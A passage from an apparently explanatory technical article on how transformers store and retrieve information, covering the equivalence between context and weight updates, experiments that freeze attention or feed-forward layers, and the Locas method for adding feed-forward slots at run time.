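By this measure, Qwen depends on its feed-forward layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, since information can take other routes when one layer fails. But their blocking test may overestimate how much attention stores. If early attention can't carry information from "Eiffel" to "Tower", the feed-forward layers receive the wrong query, and related words disappear even if all the facts are in feed-forward slots. The researchers also suggest that the way a model splits names into tokens may affect the results.

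### Changed query or changed keys?

So far, the keys have been fixed and the context has changed the query. One can also describe the same computation the other way round. Let x be the layer's input without some part of the context and x + Δ its input with it. Then

W₁(x + Δ) = (W₁ + W₁Δxᵀ/‖x‖²) x

because xᵀx = ‖x‖². On the left, the keys are fixed and the query is new. On the right, the query is the old one and each key has moved along the direction of x:

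k_i′ = k_i + (k_i·Δ/‖x‖²) x

In the three-slot layer used earlier, let x = (2, 1) and suppose the context adds Δ = (−4, 0), which makes the query (−2, 1).

| Slot | Key | Score for new query | Changed key | Its score for old query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 |

The scores agree, so the layer's output is (2, 3) either way.

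*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of in-context learning on this identity. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The paper proves that removing part of the context and changing W₁ in this way leaves the output unchanged, as long as x is not zero. Of all the changes to W₁ that reproduce the scores, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. The proof holds for trained and untrained weights, and it would also hold if a recurrent network replaced attention.

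In a whole block, the residual stream also carries Δ past the feed-forward layer. Changing the keys doesn't account for this, so Dherin and colleagues add Δ to the output bias. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and to blocks that normalize the input before each layer, as current models do.

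Many current models have no output bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, show that the values can absorb Δ instead in models such as Llama. If c_i is the coefficient of slot i, the new values are

v_i′ = v_i + (c_i/Σ_j c_j²) Δ

and the coefficients turn the added parts into exactly Δ, provided that at least one slot is active. Google's Gemma models normalize the layer's output, and there the learned scale of that normalization can do the job.

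The result was tested on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, which had to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. The prompt was then removed and new weights were computed for every token. With 32-bit numbers, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt. With 16-bit numbers, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more numerically stable version of the update raised this to 100%.

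The model still has to read the context, because calculating Δ requires running it on the full text. The changed keys are also right for only one query. If the context in the example adds the same Δ to the input (1, 1), the correct scores are −3, 1 and 3, but the changed keys give −1.4, 1 and 1.4. In real attention, Δ also varies with the query. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a single change that minimizes the error over many examples. Dherin and colleagues tried this with a one-layer model on linear regression. As they increased the number of example queries to 100, the outputs for new queries approached those of the model with its full context.

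They also describe the changes to W₁, as the context grows token by token, as steps of gradient descent, though they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes fits that description. Their regression experiment is more informative, because the changes pointed in much the same direction as those from finetuning the model on the same examples. Still, the identity holds for random weights too, so it can't show that a model learns by gradient descent as it reads. Goldwaser and colleagues similarly argue that a mathematical equivalence doesn't imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm.

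Without softmax, the context really would amount to one weight matrix that works for every query. Irie and Gershman show this by regrouping the sum:

Σ_s v_s (k_s·q) = (Σ_s v_s k_sᵀ) q

Each new token adds v_t k_tᵀ to the matrix in brackets. Such a matrix is called "fast weights", in contrast to the slow weights, which stay fixed after training. The matrix stays the same size however long the text gets, and basic models that use one perform much worse than ordinary transformers. With softmax, the output is not linear in the query, so no single matrix can replace the list of tokens.

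### Freezing one memory at a time

Experiments can separate the two memories better than algebra can. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models with some parts frozen at their random starting values. In one version, they froze the feed-forward layers. In another, they froze the query and key matrices, though the attention weights still depended on the text. A third version, MixiT, mixed the positions with fixed random weights that did not depend on the tokens.

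Two of the tasks require information from the text. In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 random pairs and then has to complete one of them. In the k-hop task, it must repeatedly look up what followed a token the last time that token appeared. After "adcada", two lookups lead from "a" to "d" and from "d" to "c". The memorization task uses about 262,000 random pairs that stay the same throughout training, so the model has to store them in its weights.

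| | All trained | Feed-forward frozen | Queries and keys frozen | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Memorization | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits memorized per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers hardly affects the use of context but severely reduces memorization. Holding the mixing weights constant harms retrieval most but leaves two-thirds of the memorization accuracy. This is good evidence that a transformer normally uses its two kinds of slots for different tasks.

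The division is not strict, since restricting attention also lowered memorization. The figure for frozen feed-forward layers may also exaggerate their importance. Allen-Zhu and Li removed these layers and found no loss of capacity per parameter after enough training. The random layers that Dong and colleagues left in place may have interfered with the rest of the model, or the training may have been too short for attention to compensate.

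The model with frozen queries and keys retrieved well, which shows that attention needs to compare tokens but the matrices that compare them don't need to be trained. Training can adjust the residual stream vectors to suit random matrices. On Wikipedia text, this model had a log-perplexity of 3.07, compared with 2.78 for the fully trained model and 3.73 for MixiT. MixiT did well on tasks that don't require looking anything up in the text. It added ten-digit numbers without error and judged whether Yelp reviews were positive slightly better than the fully trained model (92.6% against 90.6%).

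### Writing feed-forward slots at run time

Because a feed-forward layer is a sum over slots, one can add slots while a model is in use. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Locas*, do this to store a long text that no longer fits in the attention window. For gated layers, the procedure is:

1. The model reads a stretch of text, and the method averages the absolute coefficient of each existing slot.
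2. It copies the two incoming vectors of the r most active slots into r new slots next to the layer. The new values start at zero, so at first nothing changes.
3. As the model reads on, gradient descent trains the new slots to predict the next token. The original weights stay frozen.

Limits on the length of the new vectors and on the size of their combined output keep the new slots from overwhelming the old ones.

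A second version, for layers without gates, creates a slot directly from a token. The key is the layer's input at that token, rescaled to length one, and the value points in the direction that would make the correct next token more likely. The dual form of a linear layer similarly uses training inputs as keys and error signals as values. Here, though, the key's dot product with the current input passes through a ReLU, and the method creates the slot while the model is reading.

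The table shows how well Qwen3-1.7B-Base predicted whole books with 64 new slots added to each layer. TempLoRA is a rival method that trains a LoRA correction as the model reads.

| Method | Perplexity at 50,000 tokens | Perplexity at 200,000 tokens | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to 2,000 tokens | 20.60 | 20.50 | 1 |
| The same with TempLoRA | 20.03 | 19.13 | 4.7 |
| The same with new slots | 20.00 | 19.04 | 1.8 |
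| Attention to 16,000 tokens | 18.98 | 18.58 | 18.6 |

At 50,000 tokens, the new slots provide 37% of the improvement from the longer attention window. At 200,000 tokens, they provide 76% in about a tenth of the computing time. They also do little harm to the model's other knowledge. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 60.4% before it memorized a book and 60.2% after.

The choice of slots made little difference in Lu and colleagues' own comparison, although they attribute much of the success to choosing the most active ones. Perplexity at 200,000 tokens was 19.04 with the most active slots, 19.06 with randomly chosen ones and 19.08 with the least active. It was 19.90 with random vectors, so it helps to start from keys that the model has already learned.

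The slots retain few specific facts. On questions that ask for a single fact from a long conversation, the model scored 37.3 for overlap with the correct answer when the conversation was in its context and 5.6 when it was not. With new slots trained on the conversation instead, it scored 6.8. A model can evidently get better at predicting a book by absorbing its vocabulary and style without being able to answer questions about it. The training method may explain this more than the slots do, since cartridges trained only by next-token prediction also answered varied questions badly.

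### When the text contradicts a stored fact

"Attention over persistent vectors" is a fair description of the sum inside a feed-forward layer, but it leaves out much of what attention does in a transformer. The layer can't bring information from "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", and it can't store new information from the text without extra training of the kind that Locas performs. The phrase also suggests that stored vectors and tokens compete for the same attention weight, which is true of the all-attention layer of 2019 but not of a standard transformer block.

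Suppose a novel places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model must complete a sentence about where the tower stands. Attention brings in "Rome" and a feed-forward slot adds "Paris", but neither directly reduces the other. If together they give "Rome" a final score of 7 and "Paris" a score of 5, and all other tokens are negligible, the output softmax gives "Rome" a probability of 88%.

That last softmax makes words compete rather than memories, so if the text and the stored slots both favored "Paris", their contributions would add up. Attention can still weaken a stored fact indirectly, for example by changing the query so that the "Paris" slots no longer match. Layer normalization can also weaken it, because a large contribution from attention reduces the relative size of everything else in the residual stream.

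The two memories may have worked together in the conversation test. Lu and colleagues gave the model the whole conversation in its context, and adding slots trained on the same conversation raised its score on single-fact questions from 37.3 to 41.6. Those slots recalled little by themselves, so they may have helped the model find or phrase an answer that was already in the text.
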